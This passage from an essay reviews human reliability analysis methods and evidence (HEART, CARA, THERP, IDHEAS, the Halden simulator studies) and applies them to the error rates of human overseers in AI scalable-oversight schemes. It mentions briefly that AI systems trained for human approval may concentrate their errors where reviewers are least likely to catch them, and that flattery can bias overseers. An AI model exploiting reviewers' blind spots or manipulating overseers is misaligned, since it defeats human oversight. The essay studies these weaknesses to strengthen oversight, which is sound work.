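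Bell and Williams kept a multiplier if new studies supported it or if they found no new studies to challenge it, so a "kept" multiplier may have no new evidence behind it. They say that nobody has systematically researched conflicts between short-term and long-term objectives, yet that condition more than doubles the estimate for the operator and the bypass. Williams was also checking his own method, and his company paid for part of the work.

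For the task types, the two reviewed some 35,000 papers and found 175 usable sources. Most of the original descriptions, rates and limits agreed with the newer data, so the revision left the nominal rates largely unchanged. The main gaps in the evidence were for tasks at which people almost always or almost never fail, so the rates for types G and H are among the least supported.

### CARA and the air traffic controller

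General descriptions like these can be hard to match to a particular job. Bell and Holroyd (2009) note in *Review of human reliability assessment methods* that some high-hazard industries have developed their own methods. The nuclear industry has a version of HEART called NARA, with fourteen task types and rates from CORE-DATA, a database of human error probabilities. Barry Kirwan, one of NARA's developers, later worked at Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. While there, he worked with Huw Gibson of the University of Birmingham on a version for air traffic control called Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA).

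Aviation investigates incidents, so it understood the types of error that controllers make well. But it had almost no data on how often controllers make these errors, as Kirwan and Gibson (2007) explain in *CARA*. One reason is that controllers and pilots are very good at catching errors in time. If a controller says the wrong altitude and the pilot queries it, there is no incident to investigate. Incident counts therefore include only errors that nobody caught in time, and the overall error rate could be far higher.

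Gibson and Kirwan based their rates on published experiments on air traffic control, recordings of errors in simulations, CORE-DATA and, where necessary, expert judgement. Their paper, *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, gives the task types below. A sector is the block of airspace that a controller manages, and a conflict means that two aircraft are on course to come too close together.

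| Task | HEP | Uncertainty bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a unique and trusted alarm with both sound and light | 0.0004 | none |
| Giving an instruction: verbal slip | 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Giving an instruction: physical slip between two simple choices | 0.002 | 0.0008 to 0.004 |
| Routine management of the sector | 0.003 | holding value |
| Routine maintenance | 0.004 | 0.0009 to 0.01 |
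| Searching the radar or the flight strips when some items look alike | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| Identifying a routine conflict | 0.01 | holding value |
| Solving a conflict with some complexity | 0.01 | holding value |
| Planning aircraft into or out of the sector | 0.01 | holding value |
| Offline tasks | 0.03 | none |
| Responding to a visual change in the display | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Solving a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
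| Noticing an unexpected change on the radar, such as a new altitude reading | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The same controller might fail to notice a changed altitude reading 3 times in 10 but fail to respond to a dedicated alarm 4 times in 10,000. Most of that difference comes from the display, which is a strong reason not to judge a person's reliability without looking at how the information reaches them.

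A "holding value" is a placeholder for an error rate that still needs better data. All four are for the ordinary thinking in a controller's job: finding and solving conflicts, and planning and managing traffic. Gibson and Kirwan had firmer numbers for slips of the tongue and missed changes on a screen, which are easier to count in an experiment. THERP's handbook also lacks firm data for diagnosis.

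When several studies covered the same type of task, Gibson and Kirwan combined the studies' error rates with a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the rates and converts the result back to an ordinary number. For rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.01 and the ordinary mean is 0.037. The geometric mean stops one very high rate from dominating, but it can understate how many errors to expect when an analyst applies it across a mixture of tasks. Kelly and Boring's advice to convert medians to means addresses much the same problem.

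The bounds also differ in meaning from HEART's. They are the limits of 95% confidence intervals for the geometric mean, so they reflect uncertainty about the average of the studies, and an individual task could easily fall outside them.

CARA uses the same formula as HEART, but with 22 conditions chosen for air traffic control. Unfamiliarity can multiply the error rate by up to 20, time pressure by up to 11, and heavy traffic complexity, poor handovers between shifts and friction within a team by up to 10 each. Several other conditions, including weather and trust in the system, have no number yet. Gibson and Kirwan set these maximum effects by reviewing the values in older methods, mainly HEART, SPAR-H and CREAM. CREAM's values came partly from HEART and THERP, so agreement between these methods isn't independent confirmation. The methods also disagree on some conditions, such as the need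 to unlearn a technique, which has a maximum effect of 24 in CARA and only 6 in HEART.

The rate of 0.19 for a complex conflict already includes time pressure, so Gibson and Kirwan tell the analyst not to multiply for it again. Starting instead with the rate for a simpler conflict, 0.01, and applying time pressure at full strength would give 0.11. That is within the bounds for the complex conflict, though the 0.01 is only a placeholder.

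These rates are probabilities of error, not of accidents. Suppose a controller gives 200 instructions in a shift and the rate of 0.002 for verbal slips applies to each one. He then has about a one in three chance of making at least one slip during the shift. Controllers don't cause accidents nearly that often, because somebody almost always catches the slip.

Gibson and Kirwan tried CARA in 27 assessments across three safety cases, the formal arguments that a new system or procedure will be safe enough. The cases covered a landing guidance system, a display that shows the position and identity of aircraft at an airport, and a low-visibility procedure. For the landing system, they could compare their results with an earlier HEART analysis, and most of the estimates were within a factor of ten of each other. The HEART analyst had used only types F and G, while CARA's more specific descriptions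 let Gibson and Kirwan use six types and apply fewer conditions. They note that this compared two sets of estimates and didn't test whether either was right.

In the other two cases they replaced analysts' own judgements, and some estimates rose while others fell. The new analysis also showed that a dedicated alarm with sound and light would make the controllers much more reliable, which the earlier one hadn't shown.

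### Rating the whole task or its steps

In Bell and Swain's example of restoring a pump to service after a test, THERP gave a failure probability of about 0.009. A HEART analyst would probably choose type F and start at 0.003, which takes only a few minutes. NARA has a task type for almost exactly this job, with a rate of 0.007. The three figures are within a factor of three of each other.

Rating a whole task has other advantages besides speed. A THERP analyst can only add up the errors she has thought of, while a rate for a whole task, if it comes from people who really did such tasks, also includes the errors nobody listed. It also reflects any dependence between the steps and any errors people caught and corrected, so the analyst doesn't have to guess at either. An analyst can also use it early in a design, before anyone has written a procedure to divide into steps.

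Rating a whole task at once makes it harder to tell what went wrong or what to change. For the version of the pump test with badly placed switches and a sticking valve, THERP gave about 0.03. A HEART analyst could treat the layout as a full case of controls that work against expectations, multiply by 8 and get 0.024, which is close. But she couldn't say how much of that came from the switches and how much from the valve, which an engineer who could afford to fix only one would need to know.

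Checking by a second person is even harder to assess with HEART. Type F already includes "some checking", and one of the 38 conditions triples the error rate if checking is inadequate, but HEART has no equivalent of THERP's levels of dependence. To decide whether to add a checker, or how independent the checker should be, the analyst has to estimate each person's probability of failure separately.

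Analysts often combine the two approaches. The tasks that earlier experts had judged for the airport display were too broad to match any of CARA's types, so Gibson and Kirwan had to break the work into smaller tasks with simple fault trees before looking up a rate.

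## How accurate the estimates have proved

In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid for a trial in which experts estimated error rates for 35 tasks at boiling water reactors, either by giving a number directly or by comparing tasks in pairs. Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, found that the experts were consistent with one another and that their estimates agreed fairly well with those from other sources. Experts can agree on an error rate and still be wrong, but Comer and colleagues couldn't check whether the estimates were right because nobody had counted how often operators made these errors.

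Later studies have compared the estimates with observed errors, and others have measured how much analysts disagree. The estimates are most accurate for routine tasks and much less accurate for emergencies in which the crew has to work out what is happening.

### Predicted and observed error rates

In 1996 and 1997, Barry Kirwan, who later worked on CARA, published the best-known comparison of estimates with recorded errors. He gave 30 analysts descriptions of 30 tasks and two days to estimate the error rates, most of which he already had from observations in CORE-DATA. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, another method from the British nuclear industry.

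*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reports that 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the recorded rate. About three-quarters of the analysts produced estimates that correlated significantly with the recorded rates. JHEDI leaned furthest towards predicting too many errors, followed by HEART and then THERP.

A factor of 10 is a generous margin. An analyst who estimated 0.01 for every task would count as accurate on every task with a recorded rate between 0.001 and 0.1. His estimates wouldn't correlate with the recorded rates, so the correlations are better evidence that the methods can distinguish error-prone tasks from safe ones.

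Kirwan also compared the analysts' accuracy with how accurate they thought they were, and the two overlapped by only 23%. Overconfidence and underconfidence were equally common. So an analyst's confidence is a poor guide to which estimates are among the 28% that were wrong by more than a factor of 10.

The tasks suited the methods. Most involved maintenance, and Kirwan left out any that required people to reason through an unfamiliar problem. Each task also needed a recorded error rate, which is hard to get for an error that almost never happens.

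Maguire tried HEART outside the nuclear industry, on landing, hovering and transit flights. His estimates were within a factor of 10 of error rates from a US Army database of aircrew performance. But those error rates were rough estimates too. Crews seldom report errors that don't lead to an incident, so Maguire had to adjust the recorded rates using the number of flights per year.

An estimate can also be close to the average error rate while the analyst is wrong about what causes the errors. Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory under 12 combinations of motivation, workload and amount of information. They failed to service a machine in time at an average rate of 0.029. THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the multiplier, and SLIM, which converts judgements about working conditions into an error rate, gave 0.037. All three are good estimates by the standards of the field. But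 when judges ranked the 12 combinations by difficulty, their ranking correlated at only 0.38 with the real one. They expected workload to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information mattered more.

Boring and colleagues point out that the judges weren't experts in the methods. They also doubt that servicing a machine late was always an error, because the participants had some incentive to delay it so that they could finish more parts.

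### Control-room crews in simulated emergencies

The largest test of HRA on emergencies, reported in the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), took place at Halden, Norway, in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each worked through two kinds of accident, once in a standard version and once with complications. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often crews would fail at particular actions. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the researchers who assessed the crews hadn't seen the predictions.

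In the first accident, a tube breaks in one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, and the crew has to find and isolate the damaged generator. In the second, the steam generators lose their water supply. Before they run dry, the crew must start "bleed and feed", emergency cooling that releases hot water from the reactor and pumps in cold. Simulator problems left ten usable crews for the second accident.

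| Action | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the damaged steam generator | Standard | 0 of 14 |
| Find and isolate the damaged steam generator | Some radiation readings have failed | 7 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | Standard | 0 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | Two of the three water-level readings are wrong | 7 of 10 |
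| Start bleed and feed before the reactor core is damaged, after missing the first deadline | Two of the three water-level readings are wrong | 0 of 7 |

Many of the analyses underestimated the failure rates for the hardest actions, and the NRC describes this as fairly systematic. Some analysts had left out diagnosis. Others had identified the right problems in their written analysis but hadn't raised the estimated error rate to match. In the second accident, some crews were watching the water levels but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the supply that they didn't consider whether the readings made sense. An analyst who assumes that a crew with a good procedure will succeed can easily miss this.

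The last row of the table casts doubt on how analysts treat dependence. Most teams used THERP's formulas, or methods based on them, to raise the probability that a crew would fail again after missing the first deadline. At high dependence, each of the seven crews would have had at least an even chance of failing again. If the crews are independent of one another, the chance that all seven would then succeed is less than 1 in 100. At moderate dependence it is about 1 in 3, so the result isn't strong evidence against the weaker levels. The NRC's explanation is that crews kept getting new information as the plant changed, while analysts concentrated on facts that stayed the same, such as whether the same people were following the same procedure.

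The simulator was a much less precise check on the easy actions. If 14 crews attempt an action and none fails, the NRC's 90% range for the true failure rate runs from 0.0001 to 0.13, so two predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand could both fall within it. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whether the analysts had ranked the actions correctly by difficulty. They judged difficulty partly by how much trouble the crews had, including crews that succeeded.

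Taken together, the predictions mostly ranked the actions in their real order of difficulty, but individual analyses often didn't. In some analyses, the predicted error rates varied by no more than a factor of 10, although the actions differed greatly in difficulty.

### How far analysts disagree

In the late 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran an exercise that showed how early in an analysis disagreement can start. Fifteen teams studied jobs including routine testing of the system that supplies water to the steam generators at a German reactor.

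At first every team used its own approach, and the teams divided the job so differently that the organisers could hardly compare the results. The organisers then gave everyone the same two human failures to analyse, but the estimates still varied widely. Finally, they described a single failure completely and asked only for its probability. The spread narrowed but was still considerable. Some teams had used different THERP tables, and others had picked different rows from the same table.

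THERP and SLIM often gave similar answers at Ispra, but some teams had used THERP's rates to calibrate SLIM, which weakens the agreement as evidence of accuracy. Nobody compared any of the estimates with real performance, so the exercise couldn't show which team was closest.

The disagreement at Halden was also large, although all the teams had the same detailed descriptions of the scenarios and strict definitions of each failure. Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the highest remaining prediction was typically about 100 times the lowest for the broken tube, and 10 times or slightly more for the lost water supply. A team could give one of the highest estimates for one action and one of the lowest for the next.

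Nearly every team at Halden used a different method, so it is hard to say how much of the spread came from the methods and how much from the analysts using them. In the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006), Forester and colleagues had already listed two frequent criticisms of HRA, that analysts treat human performance inconsistently and that different methods make different assumptions.

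A later study at an American plant was meant to separate the two. Nine teams, with two or three using each of four methods, predicted how four crews would do in three simulated accidents. The teams could visit the plant, interview trainers and watch a crew in the simulator, which some of the Halden analysts had wanted to do but could not.

The teams still disagreed significantly, but the NRC found less variation than at Halden. In most cases, the predicted error rates fell as the actions got easier. Teams using ASEP, a shortened version of THERP, agreed somewhat better than teams using SPAR-H.

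Some of the agreement was superficial, because two teams could give an action similar error rates for quite different reasons. One team might expect the crew to misunderstand the situation, while the other expected them to understand it but carry out the response badly. The plant would need to change its displays or training in the first case and perhaps its controls in the second, so the matching numbers wouldn't help a manager decide what to do.

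The researchers traced the differences to both the methods and the analysts. The methods gave too little guidance on complexity and on how finely to divide a task. The analysts drew different conclusions from interviews with trainers and had different standards for assuming that a crew would catch its own mistakes. Some set a stricter standard because they wanted a conservative result. A few also tried to make up for a method they thought was weak on diagnosis. This is sensible, but the final number then depends on whether the analyst noticed the weakness.

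### Replacing old judgements with data

Better data could reduce the need for these judgements. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), who work for the NRC, say in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* that many conventional methods never had a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. To address this, they carried out a large review of published error data and sorted the data into 27 tables.

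The first three tables give base error rates for the factors that can cause failure most directly: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The next 17 cover the effects of other conditions, such as noise, fatigue and interruptions. The rest include tables on how conditions combine, how one failure affects another, how people recover from errors, and situations in which a high percentage of people failed.

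Xing and colleagues have to adapt published error rates before using them in a new method. They first classify each rate by the kind of mental work involved, such as detecting a signal or making a decision. If a study measured several conditions at once, they try to separate the effect of each. They then combine results across studies, check whether the rates are reasonable and calibrate them.

This lets an analyst trace a multiplier back to the studies behind it, which Williams never made possible for HEART's original database. But expert judgement is still one of the sources, and someone has to judge whether, say, an interruption in an aviation experiment resembles one in a control room.

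Simulator training is another source of data. The NRC's SACADA system collects records of how licensed operators perform in training scenarios, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX framework extracts error rates from simulator records. Both can supply the denominator that Rigby found lacking in factory reports, because simulator records show how many crews attempted an action as well as how many failed.

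Simulator data can't reproduce the real mix of situations, because trainers want practice on difficult problems and operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Boring and colleagues describe a similar problem in research. If an experimenter combines several bad conditions to make sure that crews err, the resulting error may have little importance outside the simulator. Altman's group ran into the same difficulty with laboratory error rates.

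Some researchers simulate the operators as well as the plant. A program can repeat a rare scenario thousands of times, which is impractical with real crews. One such program, MAPPS, models maintenance workers. It was available at Ispra, but the organisers didn't compare it with the other methods, partly because its estimates never went below 0.01. A language model could also play the operator and would probably give more varied responses. Its error rate couldn't be applied to human crews until somebody had compared the two in the same scenarios, and a comparison on common errors wouldn't validate it for rare ones.

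### Putting a floor under the estimate

An analyst can easily calculate an error rate far below any she could observe. Suppose an operator omits a step with probability 0.003, a checker misses the omission with probability 0.05, and the operator fails to respond to an alarm with probability 0.0005. If the analyst treats these failures as independent, her estimate of the chance that the error goes uncorrected is 0.003 × 0.05 × 0.0005, or 75 in a billion.

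Many analysts reject such a figure and use a minimum instead. British analysts call the minimum for what people can reliably achieve a "human performance limiting value". The minimum joint probability that Presley and colleagues studied is the equivalent for several human failures in one accident. A typical error rate for a single action is seldom below 1 in 100,000, the bottom of Boring's range. Using that as the minimum would raise the analyst's estimate by a factor of about 130.

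The analyst has good reason to set a floor on her estimate, because her calculation covers only the failures she has listed. The floor is a crude allowance for the ones she has left out. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the written procedure is wrong, in which case the operator and checker both follow it and the alarm never sounds. The true probability of failure is then about 1 in 10,000, however small the product of her other three numbers is.

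The same example shows that a floor doesn't measure the true error rate. The true rate here is ten times the floor of 1 in 100,000, but the analyst can't tell this from her calculation. At a better plant, the true rate could be far below the floor. Nobody has watched people perform such a task often enough to measure the rate, and the floor would be the same if they had all been more careful. A minimum can also be arbitrary, as in MAPPS, where the limit of 0.01 is more than three times THERP's nominal rate for misreading an analog meter.

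IDHEAS-DATA has a separate table of the lowest error rates, recorded for people working under the best conditions. Xing and colleagues use it to estimate the lowest HEP for each kind of mental work. These data give some empirical support for a lower limit on HEPs, but only down to the lowest rates that anyone has measured by counting errors.

Floors can also distort results when an analyst applies them mechanically. If a risk model contains a thousand combinations of human failures and each has a minimum of 1 in a million, the floors alone can contribute about 1 in 1,000 to the total. They also hide improvements, because cutting a calculated probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion doesn't change the reported figure.

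### Does an error have a rate of its own?

Edward Dougherty, an American reliability analyst, argued in 1990 that the established methods gave too little weight to context and to how people think. Analysts using them started with a failure rate for the person and then adjusted it. Dougherty thought they had to start with the situation, and he called for a second generation of methods.

Erik Hollnagel, the psychologist who developed CREAM, argued that people call an action an error after they know how it turned out, and that the same habits produce both successes and failures. For example, an operator who skips a familiar warning saves a little time on 99 shifts and causes an accident on the hundredth. An analyst could count this as one error or a hundred. Hollnagel concluded that a human error probability has little meaning unless the analyst specifies the conditions, and that the conditions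 often matter more than the person.

The Halden results support much of this. Every crew found the damaged steam generator when the radiation readings worked, and half failed to find it when some of the readings didn't. Suppose those rates are exactly right. The average error rate is then 0.005 if some readings fail in 1 broken-tube accident out of 100, and 0.05 if they fail in 1 out of 10. The crews are equally skilled in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of situations, μ.

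Some error rates are still useful despite this criticism. An average rate can be stable when the mix of cases is stable, even if the rates for individual cases differ greatly, as with the pharmacist's rate for misreading prescriptions. The criticism is most serious for rare emergencies, where nobody knows the mix of cases.

Defenders of HRA reply that a risk model needs only rough numbers. If one human failure contributes a thousand times as much to the risk of an accident as another, an analyst can be wrong by a factor of 10 on both and still tell the plant which to fix first. Leaving people out of the model would be worse, because that amounts to assuming they never fail. If the numbers also tend to be too high, mistakes in them will waste money more often than they reduce safety. Comer and colleagues likewise thought expert judgement was a feasible way to get the estimates that risk assessments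 needed while there were no error counts.

The argument about ranking is reasonable when the differences are large, but an analyst still has to get the order roughly right, and at Halden many didn't. The argument about caution is weaker, because none of the methods tested there gave consistently high estimates. The NRC warns regulators against assuming that a method is inherently conservative and using it for screening, where an analyst sets aside any human failure whose estimated probability is low enough. The estimates were most often too low for the hardest actions, so screening could remove the failures that most need a closer look.

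## What the estimates suggest for one careful consultation

None of the HRA tables has an entry for answering a question on which a larger system depends, so anyone who wants an error rate for Hugh has to borrow one from another kind of work. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A consultation is similar enough to some task in the tables that a careful person would fail at both about equally often.
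2. An analyst can judge the conditions of the consultation, such as time and familiarity, well enough to adjust the rate.
3. The failures behind the tabulated rate are the ones that matter to the system.

If all three premises are true, the adjusted rate is a reasonable forecast for ordinary questions. Someone running a real system of overseers could test each premise. She could slip questions with known answers into the overseers' work and count the mistakes. She could have two analysts score the same consultations separately, then check whether overseers fail more often where the scores are worse. She could also trace a sample of wrong answers to see how many changed the final result. Without tests like these, the HEART figures for the two consultations below are only illustrations.

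### A simple factual question

Suppose a copy of Hugh receives a two-page inspection report on the footbridge and has to say what load the inspectors used to test the bridge. He is rested, he has answered thousands of questions like this, and he has time to reread his answer. This fits fairly well with HEART's type G, a familiar, routine task done by a highly trained and motivated person. The nominal error rate for type G is 0.0004, or one wrong answer in 2,500.

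An analyst can only adjust this rate upwards. If Hugh has rarely seen a report with this layout, the analyst might apply a tenth of the maximum effect for unfamiliarity, which multiplies the rate by 2.6. If the report also mentions several other loads, she might apply a fifth of the maximum effect for a low signal-to-noise ratio, which multiplies the rate by another 2.8. Together, these two mild conditions raise the rate to about 0.003, which makes Hugh about seven times as likely to be wrong. If he also hurries, type D might be a better match, with a rate of 0.09.

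Getting a lower rate requires changing the task. Type H (0.00002) covers a person who responds to a system that accurately interprets the situation for him. Software that highlights the loads in the report might bring Hugh closer to type H, but only if it almost never misses one.

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, gives a higher error rate. It uses the data in IDHEAS-DATA to set separate rates for detecting something, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and coordinating with other teams. Under the best conditions, the rate is 0.0001 for detecting or acting and 0.001 for each of the other three. Hugh has to find the number, understand what it refers to and write it down, so his combined rate is about 0.0012, three times the rate for type G. The underlying data come from people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it, so the analyst shouldn't lower the rate again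 to account for Hugh rereading his answer.

### Judging a three-page argument

Another copy of Hugh has to judge whether a three-page argument proves that the bridge is safe. This is closest to type C, a complex task that takes a high level of comprehension and skill. Type C has a nominal error rate of 0.16, 400 times the rate for the factual question.

At a nominal rate as high as 0.16, HEART's formula gives a probability above 1 for any set of conditions that multiplies the rate by more than 6.25. A tenth of the maximum effect for unfamiliarity already raises the rate to 0.42, and a tenth of the maximum effect for a shortage of time doubles that to 0.83. An analyst therefore can't use HEART to distinguish a difficult judgement from an almost hopeless one.

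In IDHEAS-ECA, the error rate depends on what makes the argument hard to understand. If the argument only requires a high level of comprehension, the rate is 0.01. If the reader has to keep several relations in mind at once and can't group them, the rate is 0.02 for two relations, 0.045 for three, 0.1 for four and 0.3 for more than four. So HEART's 0.16 is plausible if Hugh must consider four or five things together, but it looks far too high for an argument he can follow one line at a time.

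This suggests that Hugh could lower the rate in HCH by sending each step of the argument to a different copy. If there are 20 steps and the copies have an error rate of 0.003 per step, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.06. That chance would stay below 0.16 as long as the error rate per step was below about 0.009. But this only works if the flaw is inside one of the steps. An argument can consist of 20 correct steps and still be flawed because it never considers how the bridge behaves in the cold.

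A single error rate also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose 1 argument in 20 is flawed, and Hugh approves 60% of the flawed arguments and rejects 1% of the sound ones. He is wrong about 4% of the time, which is much lower than the rate for type C, even though he approves most of the flawed arguments. If half the arguments were flawed, he would be wrong about 30% of the time without being any worse at judging them. If a system relies on Hugh to stop flawed arguments, the relevant failure rate is 60%.

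### Measured error rates in similar work

Error counts from programming and spreadsheets are a useful check on these figures, because writing code and formulas is mental work somewhat like Hugh's. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has compiled many of these counts. His *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) puts the error rate for simple but nontrivial mental actions, such as doing a calculation, at 1% to 5%. His *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions, such as typing a word.

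| Work | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, spelling or pointing to a cell | Action | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Software, more than 6,000 inspections in industry | Line of code | 1.9% |
| Software, National Software Quality Experiment | Line of code | 2.0% |
| Software, 2,500 inspections at Cisco | Line of code | 3.2% |
| Software, eight releases at AT&T | Line of code | 3.7% |
| Spreadsheets, 967 people working alone in 14 laboratory studies | Cell | 3.9% |

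Inspectors don't find every error, so the true rates for code are probably somewhat higher than the measured ones. If inspectors found three-quarters of the errors, a measured rate of 2% would mean a true rate of about 2.7%.

Looking up a load in a report is closest to the mechanical actions. The measured error rates for those actions are 5 to 12 times the nominal rate for type G, but still within its upper bound of 0.009. A subquestion that takes even a little reasoning is more like writing a formula, so 2% to 4% seems a better starting point for it than either HEART case.

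Judging an argument is more like finding errors than avoiding them, and people are much worse at finding them. In Panko's later compilation, proofreaders miss 19% of simple spelling errors and 34% of more complex ones. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people checking spreadsheets missed an average of 40% of the errors. Panko wrote in 2008 that software inspectors working alone miss 40% to 60% of errors. His 2016 paper gives a range of 60% to 80%, presumably because he drew on different studies.

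In one of the spreadsheet experiments, experienced developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors, fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. If the argument about the bridge contains a single flaw, these results suggest that Hugh's chance of missing it is closer to one in two than to the one in six for type C. He may do better because he has only three pages to read.

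The chance of catching an error also depends on what kind it is. Panko roughly estimates that people catch 85% to 99% of slips such as typing mistakes, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost no mistakes in the design of the whole model, such as leaving something out. In one experiment that Panko ran with a colleague, 45% of the errors people made when building a spreadsheet were errors of logic, 31% were omissions and only 23% were mechanical slips. Engineering data cover slips much better than errors of logic, which is a problem for the premise that the tables count the failures that matter.

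Panko uses these figures to argue for much more testing of spreadsheets, and laboratory volunteers may be less careful than an overseer whose answers have consequences. But professional programmers' error counts are in the same range.

### Rates for errors of judgement

Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) point out in *INTENT* that THERP leaves out most "errors of intention", in which a person makes a bad decision and then carries it out correctly. They searched NUCLARR, a nuclear industry database of error and failure rates, and found no errors of intention. They also reviewed more than 250 reports of plant incidents involving human error, which contained examples of bad decisions but no rates.

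Gertman and colleagues therefore drew up a list of 20 errors of intention and asked seven specialists to estimate their rates. Each specialist gave one estimate for the best conditions he or she could imagine and one for severely degraded conditions. These are some of the errors most relevant to an overseer:

| Error | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A checker tolerates a discrepancy | 0.0012 | 0.12 |
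| Someone notices the symptoms but interprets them wrongly | 0.0042 | 0.10 |
| Competing goals lead to a wrong conclusion | 0.0089 | 0.17 |
| Someone makes the wrong diagnosis because two faults have similar symptoms | 0.013 | 0.18 |
| Poor judgement because the task goes on too long | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| Poor judgement because the task demands too much | 0.029 | 0.29 |

Across all 20 errors, the estimates average about 0.01 under the best conditions and 0.16 under the worst. Even under the best conditions, the estimated rate of misinterpreting symptoms is ten times the nominal rate for type G.

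To find a rate between the two estimates, an analyst scores 11 conditions from 1 to 5 and weights them by importance. Gertman and colleagues work through an invented plant where the staff tend to ignore procedures and make their own rough calculations. The conditions are slightly worse than middling, and they calculate the chance of this error as 0.011. They appear to have used the weights for a different error, but the right weights also give 0.011. The seven specialists' estimates affect the result much more than the weights do.

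Such opinions can differ widely. A researcher called Ujita had earlier used a shortcut, assuming that errors of commission were a tenth as likely as omissions, and that errors of intention were a tenth as likely as errors of commission. If a person omits a step with probability 0.003, the probability of an error of intention, or bad decision, would be 0.00003. INTENT's average for the best conditions is more than 300 times higher. Gertman and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that one general rate could cover so many kinds of error.

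INTENT's rates apply to someone already in a situation that invites the error, and Gertman and colleagues believe such situations are infrequent. If 1 consultation in 50 contained evidence that Hugh could easily misread, and he misread it 1 time in 10, this would add only 0.002 to his overall error rate. They also want analysts to use the estimates cautiously until field data can replace them.

### Better people and better tools

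Judging overseers by the error rates of plant operators and spreadsheet users may seem unfair. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes typical overseers of AI systems as subject experts or people trained to detect AI failures. They could also have better tools and more help than a control room operator.

Experience alone probably won't improve the rates much. Type G already assumes an experienced person, so Hugh gets no further credit for being one. In the THERP handbook, people with less than six months' experience make at most twice as many errors as their colleagues, and the rate doesn't fall much after that. Panko cites several other comparisons with a similar ratio. In one study of spreadsheet checking, experienced users worked faster but found no more errors than the others. The handbook also doubles the error rate when stress is very low, so an expert who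 answers easy questions all day could easily lose the benefit of his experience.

These comparisons involve people who could all do the task. But when a question depends on special knowledge, choosing the right overseer could make far more than a twofold difference. For example, an engineer who knows how steel behaves in the cold can avoid a mistake that any number of careful laymen would make.

Tools can also make a large difference, as CARA's low error rate for trusted alarms suggests. But engineers can only build alarms for faults that a machine can recognise. A program can check a formal proof line by line, but it can't easily detect when an argument about a bridge omits something important. Choosing better overseers improves only their ability, while according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), how well they detect errors also depends on how detectable the errors are and how effectively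 the overseers can intervene.

A colleague's check helps less than it seems to because, as the NRC tells analysts, there are no truly independent opportunities to correct an error. Help from an AI system brings a separate problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI systems trained for human approval do research, their errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

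### Fatigue, difficulty and manipulation

A different objection is that no single number can describe how often people make mistakes. It came up in response to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute proposal for making oversight robust to human error. Irving assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of the questions in some mix μ.

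Roger Dearnaley commented that people need "a much more complex error theory". They make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, for example by flattery. Their error rate also depends on their skills and how hard the task is for them. Dearnaley added that some of these influences produce mostly random errors, while others, such as manipulation, may push people towards particular wrong answers.

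HEART's conditions cover much of this list, including hurry, stress and inexperience, and an average error rate can still be useful when these conditions vary. Suppose Hugh is rested for 95% of his questions, with an error rate of 0.0004, and tired and rushed for the other 5%, with a rate of 0.02. His average rate is about 0.0014, but more than 70% of his errors come from that 5%. His employer would therefore do better to shorten his day than to give him more training.

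Dearnaley's point about manipulation is harder to answer. HEART has no multiplier for it, and directed errors differ from random ones in their effects as well as their frequency. If flattery leads Hugh to make ten mistakes that all favour the same conclusion, they could easily do more harm than random slips in a thousand of his answers, because many of the random slips may cancel out or make no difference.

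Wei Dai, another commenter, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that a larger and more expert team could sometimes spend more time on the same questions and get more accurate answers. Comparing these with the overseer's answers would give some idea of ε, provided somebody knew μ, which he said was hard. His alternative, which he conceded "isn't amazing", was to increase ε until the system could no longer make progress on its task, and then reduce it a little. This would show how much error the designers could allow for, but not how often people are wrong.

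### From one consultation to many

If each consultation fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in N consultations is

1 − (1 − p)^N

This reaches one half when N is about 0.69/p. The last column of the table gives the expected number of failures in the tree of 1.1 billion consultations that cousin_it described.

| Failure rate per consultation | Comparable rate | Consultations for an even chance of a failure | Expected failures in 1.1 billion |
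|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | HEART type C | 4 | 180 million |
| 0.02 | HEART type E, or a line of code | 35 | 22 million |
| 0.003 | HEART type F | 231 | 3.3 million |
| 0.0004 | HEART type G | 1,733 | 440,000 |
| 0.00002 | HEART type H | 34,657 | 22,000 |

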